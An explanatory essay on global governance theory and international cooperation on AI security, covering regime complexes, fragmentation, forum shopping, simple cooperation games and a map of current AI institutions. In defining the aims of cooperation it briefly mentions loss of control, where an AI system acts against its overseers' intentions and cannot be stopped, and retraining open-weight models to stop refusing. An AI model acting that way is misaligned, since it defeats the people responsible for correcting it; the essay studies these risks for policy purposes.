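# Global governance theory and international cooperation on AI security: regime complexes, fragmentation and the limits of the IAEA model

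## What is a regime complex, and what must cooperation on AI security achieve?

Global governance means making and maintaining rules beyond the single state. States do much of this through treaties and international organisations, but companies, standards bodies and campaign groups also take part. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue that artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of global governance because its effects cross borders and the firms that build it can operate under several jurisdictions at once. AI security is the part of this subject that deals with serious cross-border harm from advanced AI, whether someone misuses a system, steals it, lets it spread unchecked or loses control of it.

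The two competing designs for international cooperation on AI security are a central agency with inspectors and a set of separate institutions that share the work without a common head. The first is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Choosing between the designs requires some terms from international relations and a clear idea of what the institutions would have to do.

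### Institutions and regimes

"Institution" is the broadest term in this literature, covering treaties, organisations with staff and offices, and unwritten norms that states follow. "Regime" is narrower. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations, while rules prescribe or forbid particular acts. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

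Krasner argues that principles and norms define a regime. States can change the rules and keep the same regime, but if they abandon the norms, they have a different regime or none. He illustrates this with the regime that protects diplomats. Spies who bug an embassy weaken it, but because they act in secret, they don't challenge its norm. The groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval openly attacked the norm.

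A regime also has to outlast a single bargain. Krasner does not count the limits both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing sanctuaries, as a regime, because they rested on short-term calculation and changed with it. Susan Strange, writing in the same volume, thought most so-called regimes would also give way once bargaining power or the perceived national interest shifted. Her doubt has some force for AI, where power can shift between one generation of models and the next.

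### The plant genetic resources case

Studies of regimes usually examined one issue and one treaty at a time. That approach did not suit the rules on seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them, which Raustiala and Victor (2004) studied in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. They found five sets of international rules on these resources and coined the term "regime complex" to describe this arrangement, in which partly overlapping institutions govern the same issue with no agreed hierarchy among them.

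Nobody designed the regime complex for plant genetic resources. For most of history these resources counted as the common heritage of mankind, and anyone could take a sample. Commercial seed breeding emerged in the 1920s, and breeders wanted protection from copying. Hybrids already gave them some, because the plants lose their vigour after a generation and farmers must buy new seed. A 1961 convention, known as UPOV, gave breeders rights over the varieties they had bred but left wild plants free to all. Raustiala and Victor call the two kinds of material "worked" and "raw", and much of the later dispute was about this distinction.

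Genetic engineering made genetic resources more valuable in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered living organisms. Developing countries had supplied much of the raw material for free and now faced paying for the improved seed. They took the matter to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the United Nations, where their numbers gave them influence. In 1983 they obtained a non-binding Undertaking that treated all plant genetic resources, including those altered by breeding or engineering, as common heritage. Eight industrialised countries formally registered reservations.

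Within a decade the same developing countries had changed their minds. In 1991 the drug company Merck paid a Costa Rican institute for the right to search the rainforest for useful genes, and governments concluded that it was better to own such genes than to share them. The FAO's members accepted national sovereignty over genetic resources that year. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 did the same and added a duty to share the profits with the country of origin. Meanwhile, trade ministers from nearly all the same governments were finishing the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, which requires members to protect plant varieties with patents or an effective system of their own.

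A traditional wheat variety that an international gene bank collected in 1995 fell under several sets of rules. CGIAR, the research network behind the gene banks, practised open access, so any breeder could expect a sample. Under the biodiversity convention, however, the country of origin controlled access and could ask for a share of the proceeds. A breeder who improved the wheat could claim rights under UPOV, and TRIPS required WTO members to offer some form of protection for plant varieties. Under the FAO's texts, the wheat was still common heritage, but now subject to national sovereignty. Environment ministries dominated the biodiversity convention and agriculture ministries the FAO, so one government could hold different positions in different forums and take its case to whichever forum suited it.

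CGIAR first tried ignoring the new access rules, then tried separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, which was unworkable because a modern variety descends from dozens of strains. After about a decade, a 2001 FAO treaty provided a remedy by pooling 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Anyone may draw on the pool, and those who sell products bred from it pay part of their profits into a common fund. The older dispute continued over crops outside the pool. Negotiators also argued over "savings clauses", which are meant to keep a new treaty from disturbing an older one, and lawyers still disagreed about whether such clauses worked.

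Tallberg and colleagues describe the emerging rules on AI as a regime complex too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define the term more narrowly, as three or more regimes that address a common issue, have overlapping members and interact in potentially troublesome ways. Including trouble in the definition is a drawback, because whether overlap causes trouble is a question for research to answer.

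### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is the degree to which separate institutions divide the governance of an issue, whether or not they conflict. Trade governance is mostly centralised under the World Trade Organization. Environmental governance is highly fragmented, with more than 700 multilateral agreements in force when *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) surveyed it.

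Their typology is based on how closely the institutions are tied together, whether their core norms clash, and whether the important actors support the same bodies. In synergistic fragmentation, almost every country belongs to one core institution and the other institutions fit closely around it. The standard example is the governance of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 govern all the later amendments, although in 2009 fewer states had ratified the amendments than the protocol.

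Climate was their example of cooperative fragmentation. In this type, the ties between institutions are loose and some important actors stay outside part of the system, but there is enough common ground to prevent open conflict. The United States belonged to the UN climate convention but not to its Kyoto Protocol, and many other schemes had grown up alongside them. In conflictive fragmentation, institutions have little connection and opposing norms, and major actors back different ones. Their example was plant genetic resources, where the biodiversity convention affirms states' rights over genes while TRIPS strengthens those of inventors.

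These are ideal types, and one issue can show all of them at once, as Biermann and colleagues found with climate. The label also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. A later review, *Governance Fragmentation* by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, cites the Nagoya Protocol as a rare synergistic case because this addition to the biodiversity convention shares the convention's aims, secretariat and funding channels. The convention therefore looks harmonious if the analyst considers only its own agreements, but conflict appears once the analyst includes trade law. Anyone who classifies AI governance will also have to decide where AI security ends.

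### Frontier models and the aims of cooperation

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model loses this status when newer models surpass it, but it is no less dangerous than before.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without the training data or help from the developer. Many developers keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can cut off a customer who abuses a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and some of those people will retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

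Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute in large data centres, far more than running one copy afterwards.

Cooperation on AI security has four aims. The first is to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. The second is to prevent the theft of model weights and the uncontrolled spread of dangerous models. The third is to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The fourth is to restrain races between rivals. With the nuclear precedent in mind, Tallberg and colleagues warn that the pursuit of relative advantage may lead rivals to overlook safety.

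### Three cooperation problems

Getting selfish states to behave is only one part of the problem of cooperation on AI security. Snidal (1985) argued in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* that some cooperation problems have quite different properties from the prisoner's dilemma, and that a remedy that suits one problem may not work for another. Simple games with two states illustrate this. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter. In each cell, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

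Agreeing on common test standards is a coordination problem. If two governments use different methods to test models for dangerous capabilities, developers must do the work twice and neither government can rely on the other's results. Each government would still prefer its own method to become the common standard.

| | State 2 uses test A | State 2 uses test B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses test A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
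| State 1 uses test B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The hard part is agreeing on A or B. After that, neither state gains by leaving, since its payoff would fall from 3 or 4 to 1, so the agreement largely enforces itself. A forum for bargaining and a published standard may be enough. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, saw room for such a body to coordinate the scattered work on AI certification and testing. This reasoning assumes that both governments want honest results. If a state adopts the common test but runs it badly so that its own firms pass, the two states are in a different game.

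That game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by informing on the other, but both do worse if both inform than if both stay silent. Restraint in an AI race can pose the same dilemma.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State 1 and State 2 each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, though both could have had 3. Krasner treats this as the classic situation in which a regime can make a difference. Fearon writes in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that earlier theorists thought cooperation was harder in such dilemmas than in coordination games, and implied that these dilemmas were more common and more basic in world politics.

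Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile, depending on how quickly states detect cheating. Suppose the states face this choice in every period, and each values a payoff one period ahead at δ times the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Each holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats undetected for k periods gets 4 in each of them and 2 in every period afterwards, for a total value of (4 − 2δ^k)/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating only if δ^k is at least one half. If detection takes one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If it takes four, δ must be at least about 0.84, so governments must value future payoffs much more when detection is slow.

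The result also assumes a later period in which to retaliate. A government that expects the winner of the race to gain a decisive lead will not be much deterred by the threat of retaliation.

Cooperation faces a harder limit where each state tries to maximise the gap between itself and others. Krasner holds that regimes cannot matter in such cases, and he cites Robert Jervis, who argues that security has few regimes for a similar reason. If the payoff table showed these gaps instead of the payoffs, mutual restraint and mutual racing would both score zero for each side, leaving nothing to negotiate about. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that a level playing field could serve all parties. Any agreement to slow down depends on whether Washington and Beijing share that view or care mainly about being ahead, and the design of an agency will not settle that question.

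The theft and spread of dangerous models pose a weakest-link problem. If several parties hold the weights of such a model, a thief needs only one of them to be careless. In the table, strict security burdens each state that adopts it and brings its benefit only when both states adopt it.

| | State 2 is strict | State 2 is lax |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| State 1 is lax | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

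Here a state that trusts the other to be strict has no reason to cheat, because it gets 3 from being strict and 1 from being lax. But it needs assurance that the other will be strict, and with these payoffs strictness is worthwhile if the chance of that is at least one in three. The confidence required in each state rises sharply with the number of holders. If there are ten others, all of whom must be strict and each of whom decides independently, State 1 needs to be about 90 per cent sure of each one.

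Monitoring in this case must cover every holder of a dangerous model, including small countries and private firms, and it must happen before a leak, because a penalty cannot recover leaked weights. Punishment may also be the wrong tool. A holder that is lax because it lacks money or skill needs help. One that wants to publish the weights on principle has different payoffs, so reassurance about the other holders will not change its mind.

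Misuse and loss of control involve more than one of these games. Governments face a coordination problem because they need tests they all accept in order to recognise a dangerous system. Firms face a prisoner's dilemma because one that delays a release to make its model safer may lose customers to one that does not. A single careless laboratory could still do the damage that all the others had worked to avoid. An institution that only had to agree on tests could manage with a secretariat and a technical committee. Keeping competitors from neglecting safety requires inspectors whom rivals will admit, and guarding against the careless laboratory requires access to whoever holds a dangerous system, even if they have never signed an agreement.

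## What do overlapping institutions do to cooperation?

In the dispute over seeds, governments took the same argument from one forum to another and ended up with conflicting rules. When institutions overlap, a government that dislikes a decision can look for a better forum, move rule-making elsewhere or help found a rival body. But institutions can also avoid such conflicts by dividing the work and accepting one another's rules. Scholars disagree about which of these effects prevails and whether powerful states gain most from having a choice.

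### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing the institution likely to decide in one's favour when several have a claim to an issue. It is common in trade. Members of regional trade agreements usually also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a government with a complaint can file it under the regional agreement, file it at the WTO or not file it at all.

Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government choosing where to file a trade dispute considers later cases as well as its chance of winning this one. A regional ruling sets a precedent for a few trading partners, while a WTO ruling sets one for all of them. Suppose a country wants to challenge a neighbour's tax on foreign magazines. If it sells magazines around the world and has no such tax itself, winning at the WTO gives it a precedent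 to use against other countries. If it taxes foreign films in much the same way, other countries could use that precedent against it, so it may do better to file regionally or not at all.

Busch considers two North American disputes. Mexico challenged American restrictions on its brooms before a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement, while the United States challenged Canada's treatment of foreign magazines at the WTO.

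Forum shopping also makes it hard to compare how well forums work. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) argues that WTO rules against coercion outside the organisation push the most difficult trade issues into its negotiating rounds and tribunals, while governments settle easier ones between themselves. A simple comparison of success rates would therefore make the WTO look less effective than it is.

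### Regime shifting

Regime shifting is more ambitious because it is meant to change the rules. States that cannot get their way in one institution move rule-making on the issue to another. Laurence Helfer developed the concept, and *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) applies it to the history of intellectual property.

In the late 1970s, American companies began to complain that developing countries gave their inventions too little protection. They first asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, for stricter patent rules. Developing countries wanted lower minimum standards for themselves. Every country had one vote in WIPO, so the industrialised countries could not force the stricter rules through.

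Developed countries turned to the trade talks that created the WTO, where they could tie patent protection to market access. Developing countries expected the talks on intellectual property to cover little more than counterfeit goods. The United States pressed for a much broader agreement, partly by threatening trade sanctions, and developing countries eventually had to accept the TRIPS agreement or lose the tariff cuts. TRIPS changed enforcement as well as the rules, since members could now take violations to the WTO's dispute settlement system. WIPO was soon helping its own members comply with TRIPS, although it recovered some of its role when later WTO talks stalled.

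### Competitive regime creation

If no existing forum suits it, a dissatisfied group can found a new institution to challenge the rules or practices of an old one. Morse and Keohane give the example of a Spanish warship that, acting on American intelligence, stopped the North Korean vessel *So San* in 2002. Officials found Scud-type missiles on board but let the ship go two days later because they had no legal basis to seize the cargo. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a navy that suspects weapons trafficking normally needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies. Traffickers can choose the flag of a country that does little to monitor its ships or always refuses consent.

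The United States could hardly amend a convention that its Senate had never ratified, and it did not want to weaken rules that help its navy operate worldwide. In 2003 it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partner countries. The initiative changed what states did at sea without changing the convention. Its members promised to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction within existing law, and it encouraged boarding agreements with countries that register many foreign ships.

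By 2012 the initiative had more than 100 participants, including Russia, and had reportedly made dozens of successful interdictions. China, India and Brazil stayed out. It still had no formal structure or explicit legal mandate.

Morse and Keohane also explain why such challenges happen. An institution should normally adapt when its members credibly threaten to go elsewhere. It may fail to do so because it does not believe the threat, or because a member or official with a veto blocks the change. The World Health Organization's (WHO) failure to adapt on vaccines shows how a central agency can cause the overlap it is trying to prevent. In the 1990s the WHO brought a new vaccine programme in-house, limited the programme's dealings with industry and finally announced that it would close the programme. In 2000 a coalition backed by the Gates Foundation set up a separate vaccine alliance, GAVI,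 with the WHO as only one of several partners.

### Deference and hierarchy

Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, identifies two main problems with overlapping institutions. States and firms can exploit differences between the institutions' rules, and institutions with similar mandates duplicate each other's work. Organisations can reduce both problems by coordinating their rules and specialising.

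One way of doing so is deference, which Pratt, in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), defines as one international organisation's acceptance of another's exercise of authority. The UN Security Council, for example, has accepted counter-terrorism rules from the Financial Action Task Force, a smaller body that specialises in illicit finance. The specialists write the standards and the Council backs them politically. States then have one set of rules to follow, and the Council does not need its own experts in the field.

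A regime complex has no agreed overall hierarchy, but some of its institutions may have more authority than others. In financial regulation, more than 20 standard-setting bodies work under the Financial Stability Board. One deals with banks, another with securities and another with accounting, so a government that dislikes the banking standards gains nothing by turning to the accounting body. Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that complexes can become more hierarchical as the links between their institutions multiply.

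Deference requires at least some agreement about which body has more expertise or a better claim to authority. If the major powers disagree inside the leading institution, they may also have nowhere else to take the dispute.

### When a choice of forums lowers the standard

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) presents a simple model of when a choice of forums weakens national policies and when it strengthens them. Each state has a policy it would choose without international rules. Each institution sets a minimum standard and gives a benefit, such as a loan or market access, to any state that meets it. Raising the national policy burdens the state, so it compares the institutions and accepts whichever offer leaves it best off, or none.

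Suppose, with invented numbers, that three forums certify national rules for testing AI models on a strictness scale from 0 to 100. The lenient forum requires 30, the middle forum 60 and the strict forum 80. The levels that states would choose on their own are spread evenly along the scale. A state that would choose *p* gets benefit *b* from joining a forum with standard *s*, minus one unit for each point it must add to reach *s*. Its net benefit is *b* − (*s* − *p*), or *b* if it already meets the standard. A state that joins no forum gets 0.

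If only the middle forum exists and it offers a benefit of 20, a state that prefers a policy of 50 loses 10 by meeting the forum's standard, for a net gain of 10. Suppose the other two forums are added and all three offer the same benefit, because the state's partners accept any certificate. The state then joins the lenient forum, the least strict one its partners accept. It already meets that standard, so it gains the full 20 and keeps its policy at 50, which is 10 points weaker than under the middle forum alone.

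The result changes if partners give more to states with stricter certificates. Suppose they give 5 for a certificate from the lenient forum, 20 for one from the middle forum and 35 for one from the strict forum, which keeps the average at 20. The state that prefers 50 now has a net gain of 5 from the lenient forum, 10 from the middle one and 5 from the strict one, so it goes back to the middle forum and raises its policy to 60.

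| | Middle forum only | Three forums, equal benefits | Three forums, larger benefits for stricter standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of a state that prefers 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Policy of a state that prefers 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Policy of a state that prefers 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Share of states that raise their policy | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of states at 60 or above | 60% | 40% | 55% |

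When the forums offer equal benefits, the lenient one attracts states near the bottom that the middle forum could not reach, but states in the middle no longer need to meet the middle forum's standard. Pratt shows that adding forums of this kind cannot increase the share of states that raise their policy, at least when preferences are spread evenly along the scale. It can even reduce that share. If the lenient forum required a level of 10, only 10 per cent of states would have a reason to change.

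Offering larger benefits for stricter standards gives a better result on Pratt's measure, which counts the states that raise their policy but not how far they raise it. In the example, the share of states that do so rises from 20 to 35 per cent, but the average increase in strictness across all states goes only from 2.0 to 2.4 points, because many of the increases are small. If an AI danger can be contained only where testing reaches 60, the single forum still does slightly better than the three forums, with 60 per cent of states at that level instead of 55.

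Partners can also refuse to accept the lenient certificate. Suppose they do this and go back to equal benefits of 20. The middle forum is now the least strict one they accept, and the share of states at 60 or above returns to 60 per cent. If market access is worth 40 instead of 20, the share rises to 80 per cent. A state that prefers 15 still stays out. The condition works only while the important markets all refuse the lenient certificate, because one large market that accepted it could undo much of the effect.

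United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) similarly proposes making market access depend on auditable records of how developers train, test and monitor their models. It warns that developers may move to countries with lighter rules, but it is an opinion article and gives no figures on how many have moved.

The model treats each state's decision separately, which fits borrowing from a development bank better than it fits AI security. A government that takes a loan gets the same money whatever its neighbours do. Guarding dangerous AI models is a weakest-link problem, so the benefit of joining a strict forum depends on which other states have joined.

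### The case for a loose complex

A single treaty may also produce weak rules, or none. Keohane and Victor (2010) argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that a loose set of institutions can do better than any comprehensive regime that governments would accept. They concede that an effective and legitimate single regime would probably be best, but think it unfair to compare real complexes with hypothetical treaties.

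When Keohane and Victor wrote, governments were already cooperating on climate change through the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol, meetings of large economies, bilateral deals with China and India, and World Bank funds. Some studies had concluded that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had done more than Kyoto to limit warming gases. Keohane and Victor argued that cooperation was divided in this way because the problems were too varied for one instrument, small groups of states with similar interests preferred their own arrangements, and governments that had invested early in one approach did not want to start again.

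They see two advantages in a regime complex. It is more flexible across issues, because different groups of states can sign different agreements without waiting for everyone. It is also more adaptable over time, because governments can try several approaches and keep the ones that work.

The Kyoto Protocol's troubles illustrate the risks of an institutional monopoly. The protocol let industrialised countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones, but studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not correspond to real cuts. The countries involved found the scheme very hard to repair. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries that could take part in carbon trading, but the procedures kept it out. For years the parties to the climate convention could not adopt voting rules, because adoption required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

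Keohane and Victor do not think the advantages come automatically, because dispersed institutions can also produce gridlock or a race to the bottom through forum shopping. They propose six criteria for telling a good regime complex from a bad one, and rate the Kyoto-era arrangements poorly on all six.

| Criterion | Meaning | Weakness of the Kyoto-era complex |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some economic competitors had no binding limits, which gave others less reason to accept theirs |
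| Accountability | States, campaign groups and the public can hold institutions to standards and impose sanctions for failure | Many states had no binding obligations by which to judge them |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate, compliance is reasonable and members gain on balance | There was no credible way of securing compliance |
| Determinacy | Anyone can readily find out what the rules require, so that firms can plan long investments | There was no compulsory system for settling disputes |
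| Sustainability | Only a large shock could overturn the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied, and other rich countries might follow |
| Epistemic quality | Rules agree with scientific knowledge, managers answer for their work and members can correct mistakes | Rules were hard to change and the process was highly political |

The criteria can conflict. A power company planning for 40 years wants determinate rules, but revising rules often to reflect new knowledge makes them less predictable. Tests for frontier AI may be out of date within a year, so the ability to correct mistakes probably deserves more weight for AI than for power stations.

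The argument for flexibility may also depend on the kind of danger. One country's emission cuts help the climate even if another country does nothing, so partial agreements add up, but partial agreements on guarding AI model weights may leave out whoever has the weakest security. The climate complex later grew to about 80 core institutions, yet emission cuts remained patchy and fell short of what a two-degree limit requires. That record does not refute Keohane and Victor, because nobody knows what a single treaty would have achieved.

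### Who gains from overlap?

Daniel Drezner argues that overlap favours powerful states, as do Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs. Following every forum takes lawyers, diplomats and technical experts, and a large state can hire far more of them than a small one. It can also press its case in several forums at once and support whichever one suits it.

The history of TRIPS supports them. Developing countries had enough votes in WIPO to block stricter patent rules, but those votes mattered much less once the issue moved to trade talks, where market size counted for more. Morse and Keohane do not think that overlap always serves the strong, but they still regard state power as a major determinant of whether a dissatisfied group has an alternative to the existing institution. Large companies may have a similar advantage. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* points out that large technology firms can pay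 for specialists in dozens of sets of rules, while start-ups often cannot.

Weaker actors have also used overlap. Developing countries led the negotiation of a protocol on genetically modified organisms in 2000 to keep some freedom from WTO rules. Campaign groups and a large European-led coalition of states, frustrated by a weak convention on conventional weapons, negotiated separate bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia opposed both bans and could not stop them, but were free not to join.

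A court case forced a more direct change. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of people whose assets every member state had to freeze. In 2002 Sweden tried to have three of its citizens removed and at first failed. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, went to the European courts instead. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's rules for carrying out the sanctions because they denied him a proper defence and legal remedy. After the ruling, the Council could no longer count on the EU's 27 member countries to apply its list.

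The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the sanctions list. From 2011, anyone the ombudsperson recommended removing came off the list unless the Council's committee agreed by consensus to keep the name. By 2013, 26 individuals had come off through this process, and the committee had refused only three requests. Morse and Keohane classify this as regime shifting by an institution, although they accept that it comes close to plain non-compliance.

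Who benefits seems to depend largely on which forum loses authority. The move out of WIPO hurt weaker states because they had equal votes there. The challenge to the Security Council helped people who had almost no influence in a body where five powers hold vetoes. If a global AI agency gave countries equal votes, small ones could lose influence through forum shopping. They would have much less to lose if Washington and Beijing controlled the agency, and might welcome an alternative.

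### Evidence since 2018

Scholars disagree partly because most have studied one regime complex at a time and have measured different things, such as conflict between rules, flexibility or legitimacy. In *Race to the Bottom?*, Pratt applies a common measure to election monitoring and development finance by tracking how national policies changed as new institutions joined existing ones.

Election monitors differ in rigour, so a good report from a strict body such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe is worth more to a government than one from a lenient body. The Southern African Development Community, for instance, called Zimbabwe's 2013 election "free and peaceful" despite widespread evidence of misconduct. In this field, more overlap was associated with larger changes in national policy, as the model predicts. Development banks are closer to substitutes, since a loan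 of $20 million pays for the same project whichever bank lends it. Pratt found no discernible effect of overlap among them. That result is consistent with the model, but also with the simpler view that overlap between banks makes no difference.

Pratt's study of deference covers counter-terrorism, which is a security issue, as well as election monitoring and intellectual property. It uses more than 3,000 yearly observations of pairs of organisations to estimate how member states' power and each organisation's features affect deference. In an average pair, one organisation deferred to the other in about 7 per cent of its policy documents in counter-terrorism, compared with under 4 per cent in intellectual property. Organisations can evidently defer to one another on security, though they do not in most of their documents. The figures measure how organisations treat each other's rules, not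 whether terrorists found it harder to raise money.

Nuclear arms control is a less encouraging case. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced how its institutions changed over several decades. At first, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the core, with specialised agreements around it. The rules were consistent, and states adjusted their behaviour a good deal. New technology and the end of the Cold War then loosened this arrangement. Dissatisfied states moved issues between forums or founded new ones, which weakened the core further, and states now adjust their behaviour much less.

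Most of the other evidence comes from outside security. Busch and Davis studied trade, and Keohane and Victor studied the environment. Kijima and Lipscy's work on education found intermediate effects on policy as rivals to the leading UN agency appeared. AI institutions are probably too young for such a test. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, still describes many of them as nascent.

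The nuclear case is the closest to AI security but also the hardest to interpret. States that no longer want to restrain themselves have good reason to abandon the central treaty and set up alternatives, so fragmentation may be a result of failing cooperation as much as a cause of it. Cause and effect are hard to separate using the history of a single field.

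## Which institutions deal with AI security now, and do they divide the work or compete?

More than a hundred international institutions deal with AI, but only a few have much to do with serious cross-border harm. They include two United Nations bodies, a network of government testing institutes, a G7 code of conduct and a Council of Europe treaty. In July 2026 a group of states led by China added an organisation based in Shanghai, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these bodies has authority over another, and none can inspect a laboratory without its consent.

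### Maps of the field

Researchers were describing AI governance as a patchwork before most of these bodies existed. In *Mapping global AI governance*, Schmitt (2022) sorted actors and initiatives into a two-by-two table by who was driving them and whether they worked inside the existing architecture, and described a young regime in a fragmented landscape. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* forecast, correctly so far, that a regime complex would emerge, with several institutions in several functional areas, instead of a single solution.

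Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic count in 2025, coding more than a hundred institutions for *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) build on that study in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* and report its main findings: the field has no hierarchy, it is concentrated in Europe, and its institutions differ only weakly in function. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith maps the same field along four dimensions, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ in kind (diversity), how much they overlap (density) and whether some stand above others (hierarchy).

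The weak division by function is the most relevant finding on whether these bodies divide the work. Specialisation limits forum shopping among the financial standard-setters. If AI institutions mostly do similar things, they lack that protection, and governments can choose the text they prefer.

Geith's mapping, however, covers only 2015 to 2024, and several of the bodies that matter most for security are newer. A count is also a poor guide to power, because a body that publishes principles counts the same as one that tests unreleased models.

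Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a smaller sample and asked what the institutions stand for. They chose fifteen prominent cases from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional or club strategies from the Global South, and China's own initiatives. For each one they recorded who may join and how much of an organisation exists. They gave it up to five points, depending on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, its own budget, a way of voting and a settled list of members. They also scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several families of principles, and combined five of these into an index:

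orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act, for example, scores −2, the lowest possible value, so it must have the maximum scores for rights and safety and zero for the other three. Twelve of the fifteen cases appear below. Breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership.

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Organisation (0–5) |
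|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
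| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All the bodies that screen their members by shared values lean toward rights and safety. The UN bodies, which are open to everyone, sit nearer the middle because they pair development with human rights. Guey and colleagues found only two cases that combined open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development: WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization that China was then proposing, and the 2023 declaration it grew out of. From this they conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance.

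The index makes the poles look further apart than the scores justify. It has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 instead of 0. The index puts the EU AI Act and WAICO equally far from zero, but if it averaged the terms on each side instead of adding them, the EU AI Act would score −1 and WAICO between +0.5 and +0.67.

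The supposedly empty corner of the map is not very empty either, since UNESCO's recommendation is as open as WAICO and scores +1.0, half a point below China's 2023 initiative. That gap would close if one coder moved one principle by one step. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable readers may score cases differently and that nobody has yet tested whether independent coders agree. They also assessed WAICO from a statement of purpose, which tends to be broader than the negotiated legal texts they used for several of its rivals.

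For AI security, the index's worst flaw is that it adds rights and safety together. A state may want strict controls on dangerous models and have no interest in human rights, or the reverse. WAICO's +2.0 could combine full marks for safety with none for rights, and China's 2025 action plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The index therefore measures a real difference in outlook, but it doesn't show whether the two sides disagree about preventing catastrophes.

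### Assessing and testing

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a short annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The General Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

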